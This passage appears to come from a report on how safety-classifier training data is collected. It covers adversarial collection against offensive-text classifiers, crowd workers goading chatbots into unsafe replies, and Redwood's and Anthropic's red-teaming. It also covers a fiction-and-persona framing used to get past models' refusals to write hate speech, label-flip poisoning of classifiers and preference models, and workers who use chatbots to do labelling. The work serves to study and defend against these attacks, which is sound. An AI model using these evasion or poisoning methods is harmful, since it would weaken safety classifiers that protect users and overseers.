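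Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries for each point, and they learned after every message whether it had got past the classifier. The points had no cash value. Half the time, the interface also gave workers a topic from a list of 1,365, such as commuting, bowling or Gouda cheese, so that the messages would vary in subject as well as difficulty.

Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on these and the Wikipedia comments. In the second round, each message had to fool both the original classifier and the retrained one. In the third, it had to fool the original and the version from round two. The average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

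For comparison, the researchers collected another 3,000 messages by asking workers to write something offensive, with no classifier to beat. A word from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of these ordinary messages, but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the messages from the three adversarial rounds. Workers used "not" more often in the adversarial messages, probably because they found that the classifier handled negation badly. When annotators compared 100 messages of each type without knowing which was which, they found figurative language in 19% of the first-round adversarial messages and 11% of the ordinary ones.

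The adversarial messages also differed in subject. Annotators classed 28% of them as bullying, compared with 60% of the ordinary messages, and 25% as attacks on protected groups, compared with 16%. Asking for harder examples may therefore change the mix of harms, so a requester may need both ordinary and adversarial messages.

### What the F1 scores show

Dinan and colleagues compared classifiers by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall (*R*), the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

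F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If one message in ten is offensive, a classifier that flags every message has 100% recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average is 55%, but F1 is only 18%. The formula doesn't count harmless messages that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 just because harm is rare.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the original classifier and two retrained ones. The researchers trained each of the retrained classifiers on the Wikipedia data plus 3,000 new offensive messages, minus those they held out for tuning and testing.

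| Test messages | Original | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from how the adversarial data was collected. It includes only messages that the original classifier had marked as safe, so that classifier's recall on them, and therefore its F1, is zero. Its scores in the first two rows show that it still had some use.

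The gap between 67.6 and 41.8 is a fairer comparison, because both retrained classifiers had the same number of new examples. But it still favours the adversarial one, which trained on messages from the same three rounds that supplied the test. The full results allow a better comparison, using the classifier retrained on round one alone. It had no training examples from round three, and workers in that round did not have to beat it. It scored 32.1 on their messages, while the classifier with three times as many ordinary examples scored 13.7. These figures are rough, because each round's test had only 100 offensive messages, but the difference is large. Some of what workers discover in one round evidently helps a classifier detect attacks written later.

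On the Wikipedia test (first row), the adversarially trained classifier had higher recall than the original, 86.1% against 81.5%, but lower precision, 71.4% against 85.3%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, it would catch about 46 more than the original and wrongly flag about 205 more harmless ones. The design of the task may be partly responsible, because workers wrote offensive messages that looked safe but no safe messages that looked offensive. The harmless examples in the new data came from strangers making small talk about their hobbies, which is easy to recognise as harmless.

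The researchers then changed the task. Workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply that both the original classifier and the best retrained one would classify as safe. Their average score rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89, because they could now imply something offensive without saying it. For example, when one speaker mentioned that they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count, which is offensive only in context. Three rounds of retraining on adversarial single messages had done little to prepare the classifier for such replies. A classifier trained on the new replies reached an F1 of 66.4 with the conversation as input and 59.0 without it.

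### Provoking a chatbot

In those experiments a person wrote the offensive text, but a company that runs a chatbot has to worry about what the chatbot writes, which may be offensive in ways that would not occur to a person. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), also at Facebook, therefore applied the method to a chatbot's own messages and called the resulting data Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

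Crowd workers chatted naturally with chatbots for 14 turns per conversation while trying to goad them into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the workers either marked it as safe or estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. Three other annotators then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The chatbots wrote about a third of the offensive messages, and the workers wrote the rest while provoking them.

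The researchers trained a new classifier on these conversations and the older data, and used it to screen a chatbot's replies. If the classifier flagged a message, the chatbot changed the subject. In a test where people had set out to provoke the chatbot, annotators judged 55.0% of its replies acceptable without a filter, 78.2% with the 2019 classifier as a filter, and 94.4% with the new one.

The test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones, so the 94.4% is probably too high for attackers who try other approaches. In ordinary friendly conversations, the chatbot changed the subject in 4.9% of its replies with the 2019 classifier and in only 0.3% with the new one, so the improvement did not come from flagging more of everything. Unlike the 2019 data, the new conversations contained harmless replies to hostile messages, which may have taught the classifier that a tense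 conversation is not necessarily offensive.

### Redwood's injury classifier

A filter that stops 94% of offensive messages is still worth having, but a classifier must be more reliable when a single mistake would be catastrophic. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial collection could make failures rare enough for that setting. They used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe because injuries are easy to recognise. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any fourth sentence that introduced an injury.

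Under their narrow definition, a sentence counted as harmful if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries. Every annotator received a separate document that settled edge cases and gave examples, so the labelling was prescriptive.

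More than 100 annotators came from Upwork, the vendor Surge and a Facebook post, but 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. New annotators had to match the researchers' answers on ten questions, and Redwood's staff checked some of their later work. Most training passages (89%) received a label from only one annotator. For each test passage, the researchers collected two labels and sent disagreements to a more trusted annotator.

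The two annotators disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test passages and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Some of that increase comes from the base rate, since two people can easily agree by chance when 97.6% of the ordinary passages are harmless. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.92 on the ordinary passages. It was about 0.62 on the adversarial ones if annotators called about 84% of them injurious, as the final labels in the main adversarial test did. The adversarial passages were therefore harder for people as well as for the classifier. A second annotator would have revealed an ambiguous case in about one in ten adversarial passages, but in almost none of the ordinary ones.

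Redwood's attack had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote passages from scratch on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if the classifier put the probability of injury below 5% and they believed that it contained one.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased the successful passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
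3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

Other annotators then labelled all the passages and found an injury in only 46% of the first-stage training passages, although contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed contained one. They found one in 62% of the rewrites. Dinan and colleagues had relied on writers to judge whether their own messages were offensive, and the messages did turn out to be clearly offensive. Judging by the Redwood figures, relying on writers' judgement seems risky when people have to work hard to fool a classifier, since a passage may get past it because nobody in it is hurt.

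Training on all three sets made the classifier's failures harder to find. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26.

The final classifier was not measurably better than the original on ordinary passages. Each missed two of 2,447 injuries. Both missed so few because they rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a forum that deleted a quarter of its harmless comments would lose its users.

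### What went wrong at Redwood

Redwood Research announced the project in May 2022. In September, it wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the announcement had been too positive and that the work "fell well short" of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a researcher produced a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he "died instantly". The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

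The contractors had not found failures as blatant as that. Most of their passages only implied an injury. In one, a woman's remark hints that her companion cut somebody's throat the day before. Redwood blamed its own instructions. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they wrote borderline passages, which scored lowest. An example can be difficult because the classifier misses something any reader would notice, or because readers are unsure. Obvious failures matter far more for safety, but ambiguous ones are quicker to write, and the task rewarded both equally.

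Many contractors also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so a trick could keep working for a long time. Facebook had retrained after every 1,000 messages, which forced workers to look for new tricks. Redwood concluded that it should have collected smaller batches and retrained much more often.

The doubled attack time may exaggerate how much the classifier had learned. Redwood suspected that it had come to recognise signs of the contractors' rewrites, such as the odd vocabulary that the tool suggested, without getting better at recognising injuries in general. Another follow-up test showed that it had learned little even from the rewrites, because with the usual cut-off of 50% instead of 0.2%, it classed more than 99% of those set aside for checking as harmless. Redwood attributed this to the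 small models it had used, so a larger model might have learned more from the same examples.

The project has had modest influence. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris of Redwood judges that it went "surprisingly badly". Ethan Perez of Anthropic told him that it had not had much influence on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are meant to stop people from tricking a chatbot into answering dangerous questions. The impression of Greenblatt, also of Redwood, is that Anthropic's simpler methods worked well enough that its developers didn't need elaborate attack tools. This is evidence against Redwood's particular tools more than against adversarial collection in general. Greenblatt still wants somebody to build very good datasets for training monitors that spot flagrant misbehaviour by AI systems.

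### Anthropic's red-teaming data

Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom than Redwood did. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the attacks that also supplied the harmlessness comparisons for its preference models. The published dataset has 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowd workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork.

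Workers trying to provoke a chatbot chose their own topics, partly so that nobody would have to write about anything they found upsetting. The instructions included a short list of example topics, along with requests to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Workers wrote down their plan beforehand and rated their success from 0 to 4 afterwards. They held five conversations at a time, typically each on a different topic.

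Those ratings are weak labels, because people often disagreed about whether the chatbot had misbehaved, even when the choice was only yes or no. For 1,000 of the attacks, three other annotators read the conversation and rated the attack's success on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and these three, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers, who judged their own work somewhat differently from the other annotators.

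About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people, or roughly 620 attacks each. The other 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30. Whether 31,000 attacks by 50 people count as diverse depends on how much each person repeats themselves. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they estimate the equivalent number of independent answers as

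*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number from each household, and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same household. If attacks by the same worker had a correlation of only 0.05 on some feature, such as whether they involved violence, 31,000 attacks would be worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones for estimating how common that feature was. Nobody has measured the correlation in this dataset, and an estimate of how common something is differs from a list of all the forms it takes. But the formula shows why the number of attacks says little without the number of attackers.

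Some workers repeated themselves. Ganguli and colleagues found attacks built on a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. A worker could produce any number of these with little thought by changing the group and the letter. Payment by the task on Mechanical Turk encouraged this, since a fifth variation earned as much as a new idea.

Prolific workers have advantages too. Some people in the study were much better at attacking than others, and practice presumably helps. A few skilled attackers may produce attacks with a wider range of difficulty than many beginners who each try one insult. Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether prolific or unusually skilful workers had distorted their comparison of chatbots, and found that these workers had made little difference. This supports their finding about which chatbot was hardest to attack, but it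 doesn't show which attacks were missing.

The crowd's 39,000 attempts left out many kinds of attack. Annotators sorted the 1,000 reviewed attacks by type and most often chose discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. The researchers saw no attempt to make a chatbot write a malicious program, although the chatbots had trained partly on computer code. The dataset also had no attacks that asked a chatbot to play a malevolent character, though a few members of staff had found informally that this would produce offensive text.

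The workers' backgrounds may explain some of the gaps. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. About two-thirds had a degree, twice the proportion in the US population. But the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's background to their attacks. The instructions are a simpler explanation for the missing code, as nothing in them suggested that the chatbot could program. Ganguli and colleagues kept them open-ended to encourage creativity, but later thought it might have been better to combine free choice with a list of harms to cover.

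### Human-written and machine-written examples

Boredom is not a problem when a language model works through such a list. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for generating hate speech by machine, and first measures how uneven the existing data was. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts, the three most frequently targeted groups account for 44.4% of the examples that name a target, and the ten least frequent account for 2.7%. Classifier performance also varied by target group. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 92.8 on hate speech about Christians and 63.5 on hate speech about straight people.

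Zhang and colleagues asked eight language models to write short monologues about 34 groups. They presented the task as fiction and gave the model a character to speak for, because a model asked directly for hate speech tends to refuse or to write the same thing over and over. They chose 2,285 characters from a pool of 457,000, each time adding the one least like those they already had. Language models labelled the resulting 791,000 texts, from which the researchers took a balanced training set of 67,000.

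Training an ordinary language model on this set raised its average F1 from 70.7 to 78.4 across four tests, three of which consisted of posts by people. The trained model beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same original model, on three of the four tests. Training on all the groups together helped more with the poorly covered groups than training on one group at a time. Machine-written examples now look like an effective way to fill gaps in topics that a developer can list in advance.

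Wording is harder to vary. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared general training texts written by people and by language models, and found that the human texts' vocabulary grew much faster as more text was added. On a measure of variety in word choice, human texts scored 89.2 and model texts 79.6, and larger models did no better than small ones. The scores for variety in meaning were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.95, so the models covered nearly as many ideas with a smaller vocabulary.

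This narrowness can be extreme in abusive text. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to rewrite toxic messages politely. One language model that generated toxic examples used the same swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common insult in the human data. Every model trained on machine-written examples did worse than the one trained on human data, which the researchers attributed mainly to the lack of variety in wording. A rewriting model has to preserve the meaning of a message, so poor examples may affect it more than they would a classifier.

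The number of examples also matters. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of general text classification in several languages, human and machine-written examples worked about equally well up to about 100. Beyond that, classifiers kept improving with more human examples, while the benefit of more machine-written ones levelled off. *PersonaHate* may have succeeded with 67,000 machine-written examples because they were more varied. Zhang and colleagues used eight models and thousands of characters to avoid repetition, and found that each addition broadened the range of the texts.

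Much of that breadth originally came from people. Zhang and colleagues derived more than half of the characters in their pool from real posts on 4chan, a forum known for extreme content, choosing posts that the Perspective classifier had scored highly as attacks on identity. These characters therefore drew nothing from hatred too subtle for Perspective to detect, which is the kind Facebook's workers learned to write when they had to get past a classifier. A developer can use language models to fill the gaps it knows about, but to find the others it still needs attackers, preferably more than 50, who are free to try something new.

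## Worker mistakes and the checks against them

A classifier learns only what its labels record, however varied the examples are. Premise 3 is that workers' answers, after checking and combining, accurately reflect their judgement. This premise fails if workers click at random or if careful workers misunderstand the question.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an example gets the same label, whether from the same worker or another one. A label is valid to the extent that it measures what the requester meant it to measure. Suppose a requester who wants to find harassment asks workers whether each comment contains a swear word. Workers would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would miss all threats that contain no swear words. A worker who marks every comment as harmless is also perfectly reliable, and would be right 99.1% of the time on random Wikipedia comments,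 because only 0.9% of them are attacks.

Unreliable labels cannot be very valid, however. If two sets of answers to the same questions correlate at *r*, and their errors are independent, neither set can correlate with the truth above √*r*. For example, if the two sets correlate at 0.25, neither can correlate with the truth above 0.5. Reliability is also much easier to measure than validity, because it requires only a second set of answers, not the correct ones.

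In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who would agree with one another when judging summaries of documents, a difficult task. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and 200 of these took a qualification test. The workers studied six criteria, such as whether everything in a summary came from the document. They also restated the instructions in their own words and applied the criteria to three summaries. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

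Despite their nearly perfect approval rates, 62 of the 200 workers missed that instruction. Only 26 passed the test, which allowed one mistake. The researchers then offered these workers ten longer tasks, which took about an hour altogether, and 12 finished them. Finding those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each.

The screening greatly improved agreement. On a new job comparing summaries with a reference text, eight of the 12 workers finished all the tasks and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had passed only the basic filters.

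But when the researchers compared the screened workers' scores with experts' scores on 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03. The sample was too small for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval was −0.61 to 0.65). Still, the workers probably understood the task differently from the experts. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts were not answering arbitrarily. Another group of workers, whom the researchers recruited separately through the screening company CloudResearch, tended to agree with the first group but not with the experts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their procedure could find workers who agreed with each other but could not guarantee that they were correct.

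### Why workers give wrong answers

Some workers do not pay attention. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave questionnaires to 1,331 workers in 2024 and asked each question twice, in different words. In the main experiment, the average correlation between an unscreened worker's two sets of answers was 0.11. Many gave nearly the same answer to every question, which researchers call straightlining. In a labelling job, a straightliner might mark every item "not harmful".

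Other workers misread the instructions. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021), Peer, Rothschild and colleagues told participants to count the faces in a picture, then told them in the next paragraph to ignore this and report zero. When 2,429 people summarised these instructions in their own words, 43% got them wrong. Many of these mistakes probably also came from inattention, since people who passed separate attention checks understood the instructions much better. Someone labelling hate speech could similarly miss the sentence that exempts quoted slurs.

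Workers paid by the task earn more if they rush. At two cents a comment, a worker who cuts the time spent on each from ten seconds to five raises their hourly pay from $7.20 to $14.40. In the summary study, one worker who had passed the qualification test later submitted scores faster than most people could read the articles. Removing that worker's answers raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

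Fraud is harder to detect from the answers, because the person working may not be the person who registered. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market, run by criminal networks, in European accounts for AI training work. A buyer outside Europe can use such an account to get past a location filter. Hiring experts is not a complete defence either. Futurism reports on internal documents, obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, about a Scale AI programme that was supposed to use experts to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call "spam", including gibberish, false information and chatbot output.

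### Deliberate poisoning

An annotator could also give wrong labels on purpose to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. How many wrong labels this takes depends heavily on whether they are scattered or concentrated.

Scattered errors do limited damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that corrupting 5% of the labels on images of handwritten digits reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from about 90% to 88%. A random forest, a more robust kind of model, lost only about half a percentage point.

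Concentrated errors can do much more damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers corrupted 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training data, and the resulting classifier mistook about 96% of trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every one of them could have lowered overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points. A safety classifier could similarly stop detecting a rare category of harm without any visible change in its average score.

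Preference models are vulnerable too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many. A few may be enough if the attacker can instead change the answers to well-chosen existing comparisons.

All these researchers simulated the attacker, so their results don't show how often real annotators do this. But one prolific annotator could easily supply 0.5% of a dataset. The 25 main annotators in Redwood's injury project each provided nearly 4% of the labels on average. Collecting ten judgements on every example would let honest workers outvote a lone saboteur, but most of Redwood's training passages had only one judgement.

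### What the usual checks miss

Requesters on Mechanical Turk most often screened workers by approval rate. Shimoni and Axelrod found that requiring a rate of at least 95% made no significant difference to reliability. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a study of six recruitment platforms, suggests a reason. Academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes, however poor the answers, so inattentive workers and automated accounts can keep high approval rates. Location filters are also imperfect. Peer and colleagues cite research suggesting that 5–10% of a supposedly US-only sample on Mechanical Turk may have come from elsewhere.

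A qualification test checks directly whether a worker can do the task, but only on the day of the test. The worker who later rushed through the summaries had passed one. Gold questions continue the check during the job, because the requester mixes them with the ordinary tasks.

A short set of gold questions measures a worker's accuracy only roughly. Suppose a requester uses ten questions with two possible answers and requires 70% correct, the threshold Wulczyn and colleagues used. Someone guessing at random has a 17% chance of passing, and a worker who is normally right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of failing. With 20 questions, these chances fall to 6% and 9%. The questions also need to include plenty of harmful examples, or a worker who marks everything as harmless will pass. Because the requester must be sure of the answers, gold questions tend to be easy, so they show little about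 how a worker handles difficult cases. Mistakes in the requester's own answers can also cause the check to remove workers who answered correctly.

Attention checks do not require knowledge of the subject. Shimoni and Axelrod compared three kinds:

- Almost everyone could do sums such as 17 − 12, and excluding those who couldn't made no difference to reliability.
- Only about 40% of workers without Masters status also agreed with two obvious statements, such as that someone who has run a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. Excluding the rest raised the reliability of unscreened workers from 0.11 to just 0.16.
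- Fewer than 20% passed all of these and also strongly disagreed that someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Even among those who did, reliability stayed below 0.5.

More than 90% of Masters passed every check, and their reliability was about 0.7. The arithmetic checks were probably too conspicuous to catch anyone, since they were the only questions made of numbers. Experience may also help workers spot checks. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found that Mechanical Turk workers did reasonably well on common checks, but most failed an unfamiliar one.

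An attentive person can also fail an attention check. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes an earlier study that used the statement "All my friends are aliens" as a check. One participant reasoned that everybody is an alien if there is life elsewhere.

Timing checks catch workers who answer faster than anyone could read, but a worker can get around them by leaving the page open. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of check on the 276 workers who had only basic screening, keeping those who had spent long enough to read the text and had finished at least three tasks. The 25 who remained agreed with one another hardly more than the original group had.

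Most of these checks remove workers without improving anyone's work. Training with feedback can correct misunderstandings, because workers label practice examples and then see the right answers with reasons. This suits prescriptive labelling, where workers have a policy to learn, but not descriptive labelling, which is meant to collect workers' own opinions, because the training would teach them to give the requester's opinion instead.

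Working with the same few people for months allows even more correction. A requester who talks to them daily, as Anthropic did, can answer questions and learn each person's habits. But any habit the requester fails to notice will affect a large part of the data.

### Comparing the platforms

In September 2020, Peer and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of recruitment platforms, with about 500 people from each of five sources and no quality filters. Both attention checks were passed by 69% of participants on Prolific and 46% on Mechanical Turk, while 81% and 42%, respectively, understood both sets of instructions. Participants could also earn a small bonus by claiming to have solved a puzzle that had no solution. On Prolific, 84% did not make this claim, compared with 55% on Mechanical Turk.

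Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific. An early version of the paper called the use of other platforms a "market failure", and *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels* (2021) disputed its conclusions. CloudResearch objected that many of its quality filters had been off during the comparison. Peer and colleagues then ran a second study with filters on, in which CloudResearch did better than Prolific on attention and about as well on comprehension. Mechanical Turk was still well behind both. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) corrected some of the second study's figures on dishonesty but didn't change the conclusions.

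Douglas and colleagues had no connection with any of the platforms. They gave a survey to about 500 people from each of several sources, including Qualtrics, a survey company that recruits through other panels. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they required participants to have an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 previous surveys.

| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics |
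|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location not shared with another participant | 53% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Remembered which video they had watched | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| High-quality participants | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| Cost per high-quality participant | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 |

To count as high-quality, a participant had to pass at least four of five attention checks, have a unique location and internet address, take at least three minutes, and leave either a sensible comment or none. They also had to say that their own data was good. This definition is strict because it can exclude neighbours who share a location, and it penalises people who admit to being distracted. But the Mechanical Turk sample also did worst on memory and consistency, which do not depend on the definition.

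CloudResearch recruited its participants from Mechanical Turk workers, so the difference between 26% and 62% came largely from better screening, which included a list of approved workers and blocks on suspicious locations. Amazon's standard filters were poor at finding the many good workers on Mechanical Turk.

These studies measured how people answer surveys, so their results may not apply to safety labels. A person who reliably reports how bored they are may still misapply a hate speech policy. The comparisons are more useful for identifying platforms where many answers are worthless than for showing where the remaining answers are right.

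### The cost of strict filtering

The strictest attention checks in the 2024 experiment would have excluded more than 80% of workers without Masters status. Shimoni and Axelrod estimate that a researcher who paid everyone and discarded the responses of workers who failed would need a budget six times as large. Refusing to pay those workers would save money but give the researcher a bad reputation among workers, including the careful ones.

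Filtering also changes who does the labelling. Masters in the main experiment were 45 years old on average, compared with 33 for unscreened workers. A requester who accepted only Masters would have received more consistent answers, but from an older group, which matters if age affects what people find offensive.

Workers also bear some of the cost. In the summary study, everyone who took the qualification test received $1, which the researchers calculated as $2 an hour. The 174 people who didn't qualify earned nothing more. A worker who has to take several such tests to find one job may spend much of the day taking tests.

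### One annotator and an audit

Nvidia avoided the open platforms for its recent safety data. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges text and images in 12 languages. In-house annotators labelled its image data, with one annotator for each item.

The annotators also helped create the examples. In one version, they received a machine-written prompt and searched for an image to match a description. In another, they received an image and wrote a prompt for it, and in a third they found the image and wrote the prompt. Language models then generated a response, and the same annotator labelled the prompt, image and response. Supplying the prompts was meant to save effort, but annotators worked 25–30% more slowly than when they started with an image, because suitable images were hard to find.

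Quality checkers then sent doubtful labels back to the original annotator for correction. Finally, auditors examined a random 10% of the annotations. If an annotator has made ten mistakes, such a sample has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing at least one. An audit is therefore good at finding habitual mistakes, but 90% of isolated ones fall outside the sample.

This process costs much less than collecting ten judgements per item, and it gives annotators some feedback. However, checkers who misread the policy in the same way as the annotator will approve the wrong label. Annotators who label their own prompts may also label what they meant to write rather than what they wrote. Redwood avoided this risk by having other people label its writers' passages. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even after quality checks, labels can reflect fatigue and differing interpretations of a policy.

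### Pay, time pressure and disturbing material

Requesters cause some of the mistakes they blame on workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. On a gold question, the resulting errors would count as the worker's failure.

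The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Three unpaid hours would reduce the typical worker's real rate to about $13.60. A union has an interest in such findings, and the 160 people surveyed may not be typical of the whole workforce. However, their complaints resemble those of other data workers.

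In 2023, contractors who reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot told Bloomberg that they were underpaid and overworked. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour and had to work very fast. In a statement printed by Fortune (2023), Google replied that its work included "rigorous testing, training, and feedback processes" and that it did not rely only on these raters to improve its AI. Other tests may catch raters' mistakes, but they do not give raters more time to avoid them.

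Better pay may improve the data. Douglas and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers gave better answers when they earned more. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, the worst answers came from people who called Mechanical Turk their main source of income but spent few hours on it each week. The researchers suggest these workers were rushing to finish as many studies as possible. This is plausible, but fraudulent accounts could produce the same pattern.

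Unclear standards add to the pressure to guess what the requester wants, and workers fear losing their accounts as well as having answers rejected. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reports that Turkopticon had heard from about 30 people who suddenly lost access to their Mechanical Turk accounts, and that some could not withdraw money they had already earned. If workers respond to such risks by choosing the answer they expect most others to choose, agreement will rise without the labels becoming more valid.

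The material in safety labelling can also be distressing. Singh and colleagues list annotators' welfare among the difficulties of collecting safety data. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer, so many may struggle to get help if the work affects them. Someone who has read threats all day may also stop noticing the milder ones. A requester could test for this by repeating some of the morning's examples in the afternoon to see whether the labels change.

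Research ethics rules offer these workers little protection. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) cites a count of 703 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2020 that used crowd workers, of which only 14 mentioned an ethics board's approval or exemption. US rules treat people as human subjects only if researchers collect and analyse information about them, and labels are usually about the text. A university researcher who pays people to read and label threats may therefore not have to submit the study to an ethics board, although a survey asking people how easily they get bored would normally need to be submitted.

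## Workers who use language models to do the task

A worker who is bored with reading threats can now get a language model to label them. This breaks premise 3, as clicking at random does, because the answers no longer reflect the worker's own judgement. Random answers differ from other workers' answers and fail attention checks, so a requester has some chance of finding them. A language model's answers are harder to detect because they are fluent and usually sensible. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed the usual safeguards to catch inattention and misunderstanding, and that models follow complicated instructions reliably.

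Workers who use the same model also give much the same answers. Suppose five workers label every comment as harmful or harmless, and each is wrong about 20% of comments, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 68% of comments, and the majority is wrong about only 5.8%. Now suppose three of the five copy their answers from a model that is wrong about 10% of comments. Those three always form a majority, so the majority is wrong whenever the model is. The error rate rises from 5.8% to 10%, even though the model is more accurate than any of the workers. Average agreement between pairs of workers also rises, from 68% to 81%, and the copiers do better on gold questions than the two workers who read the comments, so the requester would probably conclude that quality had improved.

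The damage depends heavily on how many workers copy. If only two of the five copied, the other three could still outvote them, and the error rate would be 5.6%, about the same as with no copying.

### Estimates from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an old summarising task on Mechanical Turk about six months after ChatGPT's release (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract into about 100 words, and got 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

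General-purpose detectors of machine-written text worked badly on these summaries. One detected only six of ten that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries, the original abstracts and 128 summaries people wrote for the earlier version of the task, before ChatGPT existed. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries set aside for testing.

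The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. The researchers' published estimate of 33–46% is the range between these two results. It does not account for the uncertainty from having so few summaries. Including that uncertainty widens the range to 20–61%.

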